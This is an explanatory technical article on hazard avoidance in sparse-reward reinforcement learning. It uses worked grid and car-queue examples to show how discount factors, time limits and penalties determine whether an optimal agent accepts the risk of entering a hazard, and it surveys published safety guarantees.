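# Safety guarantees and hazard avoidance in sparse-reward reinforcement learning agents

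## What are sparse rewards, hazards and safety guarantees?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it occasionally receives a number called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward in future. Engineers have used the method for board games, robots and self-driving cars. In many of these systems, the agent is rewarded only for finishing the task, and the reward has no separate term for crashes or collisions. The agent may still learn to avoid them, because a crashed robot doesn't finish its task, but this avoidance is a by-product, which raises the question of how far anyone can rely on it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) states that reinforcement learning by itself offers no safety guarantee, either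 while the agent learns or after deployment.

### An agent on a grid

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. For example, a robot might move across a floor of square tiles, with a goal on one tile and lava on a few others. A state is a full description of the situation, here the robot's tile. The actions are moving up, down, left or right. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state for each state and action. In the Lava-Gap grid of *RLang* (2022), which has 36 tiles and four lava pits, every move fails with probability 1/3, and a failed move puts the agent on a random neighbouring tile. An MDP also has a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

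A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For this grid it could be a list with one move per tile. In practice it is usually a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a move, or a probability for each move. An episode is one run, from a starting state until the robot reaches the goal, falls into lava or runs out of time. The return is the sum of the rewards in the episode, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor γ, a number above 0 and at most 1. Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, write the return from step t onwards as

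$$G_t = \sum_{k=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t-1} R_k$$

where R_k is the reward at step k and T is the final step. A reward on the first move counts in full, and each further move of delay multiplies it by γ once more. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the eleventh move adds 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, to the return at the start. Training aims at a policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over everything that chance can do.

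### Rewards with more and less in them

A sparse terminal reward is zero at every step except the last, where it depends on how the episode ended. The simplest version gives 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for any other ending. MiniGrid, a widely used collection of grid tasks, comes close to this. According to *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a successful MiniGrid episode receives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed), while an episode that ends in lava receives 0, the same as one that reaches the time limit.

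Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, measure sparsity by representing the MDP as a graph with one edge per possible transition. Reward density is the share of edges whose reward exceeds the usual baseline, and the reward is sparse when this density is above zero but far below one. In one of their maps, 3 of 101 edges lead to the goal, a density of about 3%. They set no threshold for sparsity, and they warn against treating density as a measure of difficulty. When they deleted unrewarded edges from that map, the density rose, but random exploration found the exit less often.

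A dense reward gives the agent feedback before it reaches the goal. *AlphaCNOT* (2026), which is about building quantum circuits from as few gates as possible, includes both sparse and dense rewards. The sparse reward is 1 once a matrix has become the identity matrix and 0 until then. The dense reward scores every step by the number of entries in which the matrix still differs from the identity.

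Other designers keep the reward rare and add a penalty for hitting a hazard. In the 5 × 5 grids of *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), the agent gets +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering lava. Gros and colleagues give 100 points for crossing the finish line in a racing game and subtract 20 for hitting a wall. *Topological Experience Replay* (2022) uses a harsher scheme, with a large bonus for the goal, an equally large penalty for lava, and −1 for each step that reaches neither. A reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for lava is still a sparse terminal reward by the definition above, but unlike a goal-only reward, it distinguishes entering lava from running out of time.

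People use sparse rewards, despite how little information they carry, mostly because success is easy to check. A few lines of code can test whether a robot stands on the goal tile, and nobody has to decide how to score partial success. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats the 0-or-1 success score as the ultimate goal but also measures its drawbacks. The binary reward was enough for the model to learn from in mazes, which it could already solve fairly often before this training. It gave little useful signal on the puzzles Sokoban and FlowFree, where the model almost never succeeded at the start.

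Hand-made intermediate rewards ease that problem but create another. Suppose the designer of the lava grid adds 0.1 for each move that brings the robot closer to the goal, and forgets to subtract anything for moves away from it. Without discounting, a robot that steps forward and back for a hundred moves collects 5 points, while one that walks straight to a goal six moves away collects 1.6. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) reports more generally that bonuses that recur at every step can favour longer runs and late finishes. A known remedy restricts the added reward to the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor, Φ is a score that the designer gives each state, and s and s′ are the states before and after the move. Moving away then subtracts roughly what moving closer added, and the optimal policy stays the same. But Molinghen and Lenaerts note that choosing a suitable Φ requires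 knowledge of the task that the designer may not have.

### Two routes to the goal

In a small example, the robot can take two routes from its starting tile to the goal. The short route takes 6 moves and passes through a gap in the lava. On the third move, the robot has a 5% chance of slipping into the lava, which ends the episode. The long route takes 16 moves and goes around the lava. All other moves on both routes work as intended, and the time limit allows either route. The reward is 1 at the goal and 0 otherwise.

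The discount factor affects which route an optimal policy takes. Gros and colleagues note that a goal-only reward needs discounting because without it the agent loses nothing by reaching the goal later.

### Hazards, and when they count

The lava here is a terminal hazard, meaning that it ends the episode and any chance of the reward. Other hazards do damage but let the episode continue. *LESSON* (2023) describes a MiniGrid environment of each kind. In LavaCrossing, hitting an obstacle fails the episode, while in SimpleCrossing the agent can hit an obstacle and carry on. If the gap held a glass ornament instead of lava, a robot that knocked it over and walked on would get the same return as one that left it standing, because a hazard affects a goal-only reward only by affecting the agent's progress to the goal.

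The designer usually wants a reach-avoid property, meaning that the agent reaches the goal without entering any hazard first. This is close to what a policy's success probability measures, which is the chance that an episode reaches the goal without first entering a terminal hazard or running out of time. The two differ when a hazard does not end the episode. Breaking the ornament, for example, violates the reach-avoid property but does not change the success probability.

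A finite recording can prove that a robot entered lava, but not that it would never have reached the goal, since it might have arrived later. Koenighofer and colleagues therefore class "never enter lava" as a safety property and "eventually reach the goal" as a liveness property. Adding a deadline makes reaching the goal a safety property too, because a recording can then show that the robot missed the deadline.

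A low success rate does not necessarily mean many accidents. An agent that succeeds in 90% of its episodes may end the other 10% in lava, or it may stand still until time runs out. *Generalizing from a few environments* reports the share of grids that the agent solved separately from the share that ended in lava.

Safety guarantees also differ in when they apply. An agent learns the consequences of actions by trying them, so a finished policy can be harmless even if the agent had many accidents during training. Those accidents hardly matter in a simulator, but they do on a real robot. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) sort algorithms by whether their safety guarantee holds during training, after convergence (once learning has settled), or both. They list no guarantee of either kind for some well-known methods, including constrained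 policy optimization. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) require the policy in every training episode to respect the safety limit. To guarantee this, they have to assume that a rough model of the environment is available, with a known bound on its error, and that at least one policy is safe in every environment within that bound. They argue that nobody can certify any policy as safe without some such prior knowledge.

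### What remains when the policy is fixed

The probability that the robot falls into lava depends on both the MDP and the robot's policy, which picks an action in each state. The transition probabilities for that action give the chances of each next state. Fixing the policy therefore leaves no choices open and turns the MDP into a purely random process, called the induced Markov chain. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a verification program called Storm, defines a Markov chain as an MDP with exactly one choice in each state.

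For a policy that takes the short route, the chain has two certain moves, then a branch that leads to the far side of the gap with probability 0.95 and into the lava with probability 0.05. From the far side, three certain moves lead to the goal. For the long route, the chain has sixteen certain moves. The chain excludes the rest of the grid because the robot never goes there.

A policy that chooses actions at random also yields a chain. If the robot tosses a fair coin at the start to pick its route, the coin toss becomes the first branch, and the chance of ending in lava is 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5%. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) constructs its chain this way, combining the environment's transition probabilities with the policy's action probabilities. A policy with memory needs a larger chain, whose states also record the memory's contents.

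*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) notes that verification, unlike training, does not need the reward function. Two agents that learned from different rewards but make the same moves have the same Markov chain and run the same risk.

### Four meanings of "safe"

People who call an agent safe may be making any of four claims, and the claims cover different things.

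| Claim | Starting states | Chance events | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No run reaches a hazard | Every state in a stated set | Every outcome the model allows, however unlikely | Often unlimited |
| The hazard probability is below a bound | One state, or an average over likely starts | Weighted by their probability | A stated number of steps or one episode |
| That bound holds with a stated confidence | The starts from which the test runs come | As in the row above, plus the luck of the sample | The length of the test runs |
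| The average return or cost is good | Usually an average over likely starts | Averaged, with good and bad outcomes offsetting each other | One episode, often with discounting |

In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) define what it means for no run to reach a hazard in a navigation task without randomness. From every starting state in the set, the agent must be outside the unsafe states at every time t ≥ 0. If the agent can slip at random, this must hold for every possible slip. The long route meets this standard, but the short route does not, and would still fail if its risk were one in a billion. Koenighofer and colleagues consider the standard unrealistic for some real systems, such as a delivery drone that shares the air with other aircraft that may behave very irregularly.

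A bound on the hazard probability replaces certainty with a number. Wachi and colleagues write it as

$$P(\text{the agent is in an unsafe state at some step } h \le H) \le \xi$$

and the horizon H matters a great deal. The short route meets a 5% bound for one trip. Over 14 trips, with a new robot after each fall, the chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, about 51%. Averaging over starting states can hide just as much. If nine starting tiles are harmless and a tenth carries a 40% risk, and all ten are equally likely, the hazard probability is 4%.

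A probability estimated from simulated runs comes with a level of statistical confidence. Gros and colleagues guarantee that the chance of the estimate missing the true value by more than a margin ε is below κ, where the tester chooses both numbers. Here κ limits the risk of an unlucky sample, which is separate from the robot's own risk, the quantity being estimated. If the short route has a 5% risk of a fall, the probability of twenty runs without one is 0.95²⁰, about 36%, so twenty clean runs are weak evidence against that risk. In the safety theorem of Vignola and colleagues, "with high probability" refers to the randomness of learning and of the environment models that the algorithm samples. The theorem gives a high-probability limit on an average cost, and they state that a single run may exceed that limit.

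An average return is the least informative of the four about hazards. Without discounting, an average return of 0.95 could come from the short route or from a policy that never goes near the lava but runs out of time in one episode out of twenty. An average cost is more informative if the designer assigns a cost of 1 to each step in a hazard. Wachi and colleagues state that the probability of entering a hazard is never higher than the expected number of steps spent in one, so an average cost below 0.01 means the hazard probability is below 1%. But a low hazard probability doesn't guarantee an equally low average cost. A robot that enters a non-terminal hazard in 1% of its runs and stays for 20 steps has an average cost of 0.2. With a terminal hazard the two figures are equal, because the episode ends as soon as the agent enters it.

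Discounting weakens the link between the cost and the probability of a hazard, because a hazard late in the run adds less to the cost. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for a permitted hazard probability δ and a horizon T, a suitably chosen limit on the discounted cost can let the true probability exceed δ by an amount of the order of δT(1 − γ), which vanishes as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

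## How does a reward given only at the goal teach an agent to avoid hazards?

With a goal-only reward, an agent that falls into lava receives zero, the same as for any ordinary move, but it loses the reward it might still have collected. The agent therefore can't learn that lava is bad until it has learned that the tiles around the lava can lead to the goal.

### Value spreads backwards from the goal

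The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards. Many algorithms keep an estimate of the value of every state, or of every action in every state, and correct it one move at a time. Suppose a move brings reward r and leads to state s′. The algorithm then computes a target y for the value of the state that the agent has just left. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give this target, which in simplified form is

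$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the move ended the episode} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where v̂(s′) is the current estimate for the next state. The algorithm moves its old estimate part of the way towards y. This is a Bellman update, after the Bellman equation, which holds once the values of all states agree with one another.

A move into a terminal hazard such as lava ends the episode with r = 0, so its target is 0, however good the neighbouring tiles are. A move onto the goal tile has a target of 1. Any other move has a target of γ times the next state's value.

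On the short route through the lava gap, all value estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each pass updates every tile once. The first pass changes only the tile next to the goal, which rises to 1. The second pass raises the tile before it to 0.9, and the third raises the far side of the gap to 0.81. The fourth pass updates the near side of the gap, where the agent crosses safely with probability 0.95 and falls into the lava, which has value 0, with probability 0.05. The value there becomes 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.05 × 0, or about 0.69. Two more passes give 0.62 for the next tile back and 0.56 for the start.

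Now suppose that on the far side of the gap the robot could also step sideways into the lava. Before the third pass, this move and the move towards the goal both had an estimated value of 0, so the agent had no reason to prefer either. After the third pass, the estimate for the move towards the goal is 0.81, while the estimate for the move into the lava is still 0. If an agent has never reached the goal in training, all its estimates are still 0, and it has learned nothing from falling into lava, however many times it has fallen.

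A learning agent isn't given the 95% probability that the gap is safe. It updates its estimate of the near side's value a little after each crossing, which averages the outcomes over time. If each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the target, a fall lowers the value from 0.69 to 0.62. A safe crossing, with a target of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73, raises it by less than 0.004. Nineteen safe crossings cancel one fall, which matches the 95-to-5 ratio of safe crossings to falls, so the estimate fluctuates around the correct value.

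Control theorists have used the same backward calculation to plan safe routes when the transition probabilities are known. Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction*, set the value to 1 on the target and 0 in the unsafe region. Everywhere else, the value is the best average over next states that any action offers. They start with 1 on the target and 0 elsewhere, and after n rounds each state's value is the best possible chance of reaching the target safely within n steps. They also prove that a policy with one fixed action per state attains the highest possible chance overall, provided that every run eventually ends in the target or the unsafe region. (The proof needs some technical conditions too, which any model with finitely many states and actions meets.)

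Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, use a goal-only value of this kind to train backup policies, which return a robot to a small region where a proven controller takes over. They show that, without randomness, the set of states from which the robot can safely reach this region grows outwards from it, one layer per round. For any discount factor between 0 and 1, the optimal value is positive inside this set and zero outside it. So in a deterministic environment, discounting never makes an optimal agent enter a terminal hazard if a safe path to the goal exists, because the safe path has a positive value and the hazard has none.

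### Blame in policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy network directly, and their simplest form does not pass values back from state to state. REINFORCE, the classic example, waits until the episode is over and then makes all of its actions more or less likely according to the complete return. With γ = 1, the change to the network's parameters θ is proportional to

$$(G - b)\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

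Each term in the sum is the direction in parameter space that makes the action a_t more likely in the state s_t. G is the return of the episode, and b is a baseline, usually the average return of recent episodes. A failed episode has G = 0, so without a baseline it changes nothing and the agent learns only from its successes. Subtracting a baseline lets the agent learn from failed episodes too, by making all of their actions less likely. But every action in the episode gets the same weight, so if a robot makes nine good moves and steps into lava on the tenth, the update discourages the good moves as strongly as the fatal one.

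A reward given only at the goal separates harmful actions from harmless ones only over many episodes. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of its episodes, and every failure comes from one wrong step beside the lava. At an earlier tile, the agent can go left or right around a pillar, and both ways are equally good. The baseline is 0.9, so each action in a successful episode gets a weight of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and each action in a failed one gets −0.9. In ten episodes with one fall, the agent might go left five times and right five times. If the fall happened after a left turn, left has an average weight of (4 × 0.1 − 0.9)/5 = −0.1 and right has +0.1, so the update favours going right purely by chance. After a thousand episodes, the averages for left and right are typically only about 0.013 from zero. The wrong step beside the lava still has an average weight of −0.9, because it never occurs in a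 successful episode.

A risky action is harder to identify than a fatal one because it usually turns out well. Suppose the short route succeeds 95% of the time and the long route always does. If each trip earns a reward of 1 or 0, the agent has to detect a difference of 0.05 in average reward. Reducing the typical error in the short route's average to a quarter of that difference takes about 300 trips, and the robot falls into the lava on about 15 of them. If the risk is 0.1%, the same relative precision takes about 16,000 trips and about 16 falls, so the number of falls hardly depends on the risk. An agent with no other source of information about a rare hazard has to run into it several times to learn how likely it is.

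### The undiscounted return is the success probability

These algorithms differ in how they spread credit and blame, but they aim at the same thing, a high expected return. With γ = 1 and a reward of 1 at the goal, this has a simple meaning. The return of an episode is a sum with at most one non-zero term, so it is 1 if the episode succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. If p is the success probability, then

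$$\mathbb{E}[G] = 1 \cdot p + 0 \cdot (1 - p) = p$$

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity for language models, where p is the model's accuracy and a program marks each final answer as right or wrong.

The identity gives the strongest safety guarantee that a goal-only reward can offer. An episode that ends in a terminal hazard does not reach the goal, so a policy that reaches the goal with probability p ends in a terminal hazard with probability at most 1 − p. If some policy always reaches the goal, then every optimal policy does too, and so never ends in a terminal hazard. A policy that reaches the goal at least 99% of the time has at most a 1% chance of ending in a terminal hazard.

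Small changes to the reward break the identity. MiniGrid's reward shrinks with the share of the allowed steps that the agent uses, so it favours speed even with γ = 1. With a limit of 100 steps, the short route has an expected return of 0.95 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.06), or 0.899, and the long route has 1 − 0.9 × 0.16, or 0.856. An agent that maximises this reward therefore walks through the gap and falls into the lava on one trip in twenty, even though the long route is certain to reach the goal. The long route has the higher expected return only if the limit is above about 185 steps.

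A time limit can also make risk worthwhile without any change to the reward. Pardo and colleagues describe a car stuck in a slow queue, nine slots from an exit where it receives a reward of 1. At each step, staying in the queue moves the car forward one slot with probability 50%. Overtaking moves it forward one slot with probability 80%, but has a 10% chance of leaving it in place and a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. With one slot and one step left, overtaking is better, with a success probability of 0.8 against 0.5 for staying. With one slot and two steps left, it is better to wait first and overtake only if the queue doesn't move, which succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90, against 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 for overtaking straight away.

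So the optimal policy depends on the time left, and the agent has to know how much time that is. Pardo and colleagues trained agents on this task with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. The agent that received the remaining time as an input learned to adapt its overtaking to the time and the distance. Agents without that input learned worse mixtures of waiting and overtaking, which varied with the training run's random seed.

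### What discounting does to risk

Most training nevertheless uses a γ below 1. Yun and colleagues point out that without discounting, an optimal first action only has to keep the goal within reach. A robot with no deadline can therefore walk in circles even though each step is optimal. Discounting also makes learning more stable. Pardo and colleagues found that PPO often diverged at γ = 1 on simulated robot tasks when the agent did not know the remaining time. Those tasks gave rewards throughout the episode, so the problem may be milder with a single reward at the end.

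The price of discounting shows in the two-route example. The short route, with its 6 moves and 5% risk, has an expected return of 0.95γ⁵, and the 16 certain moves of the long route give γ¹⁵. The long route is better when

$$\gamma^{15} > 0.95\,\gamma^{5} \iff \gamma^{10} > 0.95 \iff \gamma > 0.95^{1/10} \approx 0.9949$$

With γ = 0.99, a common setting, the short route has the higher expected discounted return, 0.903 against 0.860 for the long route. With γ = 0.999, the long route has the higher return, 0.985 against 0.945. Both agents act optimally in the same grid, with the same lava and reward, but the agent with γ = 0.99 falls into the lava on 5% of its trips, and the other never does.

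Discounting is equivalent to a random clock that cancels the episode with probability 1 − γ after every move that doesn't already end it. To succeed on move τ, the agent must get through τ − 1 chances of cancellation, which has probability γ^(τ−1), the same factor by which discounting shrinks the reward. The discounted return is therefore the probability of reaching the goal before the lava and before the clock runs out. Chatterjee and colleagues derive this interpretation for the reach-avoid problem in general. With γ = 0.99, the clock allows 100 moves on average. The ten extra moves of the long route add a 9.6% chance of cancellation, compared with a 5% chance of lava on the short route. Discounting counts both kinds of failure as equally bad, so the optimal policy takes the short route. The actual grid has no such clock, and nothing would have stopped the robot on the long route.

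More generally, if a shortcut saves k moves and the two routes are otherwise equally likely to succeed, an optimal agent takes the shortcut whenever its risk is below 1 − γᵏ.

| Discount factor | Risk worth taking to save 1 move | To save 10 moves | To save 100 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The risk from each shortcut adds up over a long task. Suppose the robot has to pass twenty lava gaps in a row, each with its own six-move crossing and sixteen-move detour. With γ = 0.99, crossing has a higher discounted value than the detour at every gap, so the optimal policy takes all twenty crossings. The robot survives them with probability 0.95²⁰, about 36%, although it could have reached the goal with certainty by taking the detours.

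The risk still has an upper bound. Suppose some policy always reaches the goal within D moves, and no successful run takes fewer than m moves. An optimal policy must have a return of at least γ^(D−1), since the policy that always succeeds achieves that. If the optimal policy reaches the goal with probability p, its return is also at most pγ^(m−1), because it can't succeed before move m. So p ≥ γ^(D−m), and the hazard probability is at most 1 − γ^(D−m). For the two routes, D − m is 10 and the bound is the 9.6% from the table. For the twenty gaps, D − m is 200 and the bound is 87%, which guarantees very little.

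### Discount factors close to 1

The calculations so far compare routes of fixed length. For policies whose successful runs vary in length, Ayoub and colleagues give an approximation. If L is the mean number of moves in a successful run, the expected discounted return is

$$J_\gamma \approx p\,\bigl(1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\bigr)$$

A success on move τ is worth γ^(τ−1), which is roughly 1 − (1 − γ)(τ − 1) when γ is close to 1. Averaging over the successful runs replaces τ with their mean length L, and failed runs contribute nothing. A discounted agent therefore trades the success probability, which has full weight in the formula, against the length of successful runs, whose weight shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

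The approximation's error is at most ½(H − 1)(H − 2)(1 − γ)², where H is the maximum number of moves in an episode. At γ = 0.99, the approximation gives 0.9025 for the short route and 0.85 for the long one, while the exact values are 0.903 and 0.860. With H = 16, the bound is 0.0105, just above the long route's error of about 0.010. With H = 100, the bound is 0.49, so the formula only becomes informative at a much higher γ.

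As γ approaches 1, the success probability should therefore determine which policy is better, and length should matter only when the probabilities are equal. Ayoub and colleagues prove this for Blackwell optimal policies, which David Blackwell introduced in 1962. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor from some value up to, but not including, 1. Every such policy has the highest success probability available and, among the policies that share this probability, the lowest mean length of successful runs. The proof uses the approximation above to compare a Blackwell optimal policy with another policy. If the other policy had a higher p, or the same p and a smaller L, it would be better at any γ close enough to 1, which would contradict Blackwell optimality.

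The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a fixed maximum episode length, and a reward given only at the end of the episode, equal to 1 in a goal state and 0 otherwise. "Highest available" means highest among the policies under consideration, so if a small network can't represent the detour, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will take it.

To ensure that a Blackwell optimal policy exists, Ayoub and colleagues also assume that the set of policies is finite. The difference between two policies' returns is then a polynomial in γ, which is either zero everywhere or crosses zero finitely many times. Once γ is above the last crossing across all pairs of policies, their ranking no longer changes. A neural network has infinitely many possible parameter settings, but the result still applies if the deployed agent always takes the action to which its network assigns the highest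 probability, because only finitely many behaviours are then possible.

The Blackwell discount factor is the value of γ above which the set of optimal policies stays the same. If the choice is only between the two routes, it is 0.9949. For a shortcut that saves k moves at a risk q, it is (1 − q)^(1/k), or roughly 1 − q/k. The smaller the risk, the closer γ must be to 1 for an optimal agent to avoid it. For example, an agent will take ten extra moves to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a crash only if γ is within one ten-millionth of 1. So no setting is high enough for every task, and choosing a safe one requires some idea of the risks and detours the agent will meet.

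Ayoub and colleagues also derive a general formula for a γ that is certain to be high enough, but it is far too conservative to use. For a model with ten states, where the same position at different time steps counts as different states, and probabilities in multiples of 1/20, the formula gives a γ that differs from 1 by about 10⁻⁶⁷³. In their experiments, they look for the lowest γ at which training accuracy does not fall. This is sensible if the aim is short answers, but as a safety check it would miss rare crashes, because they reduce success too little to show up in a sample.

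### Limits that hold for a perfect optimiser

Raising γ removes the incentive to trade safety for speed, but three other problems would affect even an agent that had found the exact optimum.

Damage that neither delays success nor makes it less likely has no effect on the return. With the glass ornament in the gap, training may therefore produce either a careful policy or a careless one. Often, causing damage even increases the return. If walking through the ornament saves one move, the optimal policy breaks it for any γ below 1. Without discounting, the optimal policy would still break it if this raised the success probability from 99.0% to 99.1%. Better optimisation makes the problem worse here, because a less well optimised agent might miss such a small gain.

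The second problem is that a crash and a harmless timeout both have a return of 0. Chatterjee and colleagues note that the discounted objective favours early successes but does not depend on when failed runs end. An agent that still has a good chance of reaching the goal avoids crashes anyway, because a crash would end that chance. An agent with no route to the goal has no such reason to avoid them. Yun and colleagues, who list this as a separate case, point out that every action has a value of zero in a state from which safe arrival is impossible, so only an additional criterion could rank the actions.

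The queue of cars shows how much can hang on this. Suppose that the car is nine slots from the exit with exactly nine steps left, so that it has to advance on every step. The best it can do is overtake each time, which succeeds with probability 0.8⁹, about 13%. As soon as one attempt fails to gain a slot, the exit is out of reach. One optimal policy then goes back to the queue and waits for the time to run out, and its overall probability of a collision is 43%. Another optimal policy carries on overtaking to no purpose, and its collision probability is 61%. They have the same return, and training on that return can't favour the more careful one. (A penalty for collisions would separate them, but brings difficulties of its own.)

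Some training code treats the time limit as an interruption and uses the estimated value of the last state as the target at a timeout. Pardo and colleagues recommend this when the real task has no deadline. Waiting is then better than crashing wherever the agent can still reach the goal. If the agent is walled in, waiting is no better than crashing, because the estimated value there should also be zero.

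Third, the highest attainable success probability may be too low. If the only way to the goal leads through a gap with a 30% chance of a fall, the optimal policy reaches the goal on 70% of trips and sends the robot into the lava on the rest. The designer may want a hazard probability of at most 1%. Standing still would meet that requirement, but its return is 0, so training moves the agent away from it. The car above could likewise have avoided any collision risk by staying in the queue throughout, but its chance of making the exit would have been 0.2% instead of 13%. An optimal agent accepts a collision risk of at least 43% for that difference.

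The training record doesn't show this situation either. An average return that levels off at 0.7 could mean that the agent has more to learn, or that 0.7 is the best possible on that map. To tell which, someone has to calculate the best achievable probability from a model of the environment, as Chatterjee and colleagues do. Someone must then decide whether the robot should make the trip at all. The agent can't decide this from a goal-only reward, because refusing a trip is never worth more than attempting it.

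## Do penalties and cost limits make avoidance certain?

To make a crash worse for an agent than losing its chance of success, designers usually add a penalty, so that entering a hazard gives a reward of −P instead of 0. Even a small penalty gives a car that can no longer make its exit a reason to wait in the queue rather than keep overtaking.

A penalty can also make staying still the best choice. Suppose a trip ends in lava with probability q, for a reward of −P, and otherwise at the goal, for a reward of 1. Without discounting, its expected return is (1 − q) − qP, which is below the 0 for staying still when q exceeds 1/(1 + P). With P = 99, an optimal agent refuses any such trip with a risk above 1%. But a penalty only changes how much the agent gains by avoiding the hazard. It leaves dangerous actions available, unlike a shield, which blocks them, so an optimal agent still takes them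 if their expected return is high enough.

### A rarer hazard needs a larger penalty

In the two-route example, the short route saves ten moves but leads into the lava with probability q on the third move. Discounting multiplies a penalty on that move by γ², so the long route has the higher expected return when

$$\gamma^{15} > (1-q)\gamma^{5} - q\gamma^{2}P \iff P > \frac{(1-q)\gamma^{5} - \gamma^{15}}{q\,\gamma^{2}}$$

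With γ = 0.99 and a risk of 5%, the threshold on the right-hand side is 0.0434/0.0490, or about 0.89. An optimal robot therefore takes the detour if the penalty is 0.9 but walks through the gap if it is 0.8. At a risk of 0.5%, the threshold rises to 0.0862/0.0049, or about 17.6. It is 185 at 0.05% and about 93,000 at one in a million.

The saved moves are worth about 0.091 whatever the risk of a fall, but the expected loss from a fall shrinks in proportion to that risk. At a 5% risk, the lost chance of success offsets about half of the 0.091 without any penalty. At 0.5%, it offsets only a twentieth, so the penalty must offset the rest for the agent to avoid the hazard.

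The same formula gives the risk that an optimal robot accepts for a given penalty. Even with a penalty as large as the reward for success (P = 1), the robot walks through the gap whenever the risk is below 4.7%, about half the 9.6% threshold without a penalty. No fixed penalty is large enough for every environment, and any formula for a sufficient one has to assume limits on how small the risks can be or how long the detours are.

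### When every action has one outcome

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a penalty for environments without chance. Each action has one certain outcome, but an accident may become unavoidable some time before it happens. Their example is a car so close to a pedestrian that it can't stop in time even if it brakes at once. They assume that from any such irrecoverable state, the accident follows within H* steps, whatever the agent does. After the accident, the agent remains in the unsafe state and receives −C on every further step. In any state that offers both, every safe action then has a higher optimal value than every unsafe one if

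$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step of the task. The proof compares two extremes. An unsafe action can bring at most H* steps of the highest reward, followed by −C forever. A safe action brings at least the lowest reward forever, because the agent can stay safe from then on. The condition makes C large enough for the worst safe run to beat the best unsafe one.

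With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H* = 10, the penalty C has to exceed 0.106. The agent receives it on every step from the accident onward, so it is equivalent to a single penalty of C/(1 − γ), or 10.6. If the accident can come up to 100 steps after the fatal decision, the single penalty rises to 173, because discounting weakens later penalties.

The lemma doesn't cover the lava gap, where the same move is usually harmless and occasionally fatal. A single penalty of 10.6 would not keep an optimal robot out of a gap with a 0.5% risk. Thomas and colleagues also prove a theorem for an agent that learns its own model of the environment, but it requires the agent to plan for the worst next state that the model allows. In their experiments with simulated running and hopping robots, their algorithm averaged over the model's predictions instead. Planning for the worst had worked less well,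 probably because it discouraged exploration. The algorithm had far fewer safety violations than several methods that learn without a model, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that result.

### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, allow for chance. They look for the smallest penalty at which every optimal policy makes the probability of a terminal hazard as low as possible, and they work without discounting. Their formula uses two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the longest expected time until an episode ends, from any starting state and under any policy that is certain to end it eventually. The controllability C (unrelated to the penalty C above) measures how much the agent's choices matter. For each pair of policies, take the state in which their chances of a safe ending differ most. C is the smallest such difference over all pairs.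 The reward for entering a hazard, which they call the Minmax penalty, is then

$$\bar R_{\text{MIN}} = \min\left\{R_{\text{MIN}},\ (R_{\text{MIN}} - R_{\text{MAX}})\,\frac{D}{C}\right\}$$

where R_MIN and R_MAX are the lowest and highest rewards in the task.

They illustrate the problem with a chain of four states: a start, a crash state, an intermediate state and a goal. Every move brings a reward of −1. At the start, action a₁ leads to the intermediate state with probability 1 − p and to the crash with probability p, and action a₂ reverses these probabilities. From the intermediate state, either action reaches the goal with probability 1 − p and otherwise leaves the agent where it is.

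With p = 0, reaching the goal takes two moves and gives a total reward of −2, while crashing takes one move and gives −1, so the optimal policy is to crash immediately. Reaching the goal is better only if the reward for crashing is below −2. With p above 0, the agent spends an average of 1/(1 − p) moves in the intermediate state, which lowers the total reward for reaching the goal and increases the advantage of crashing.

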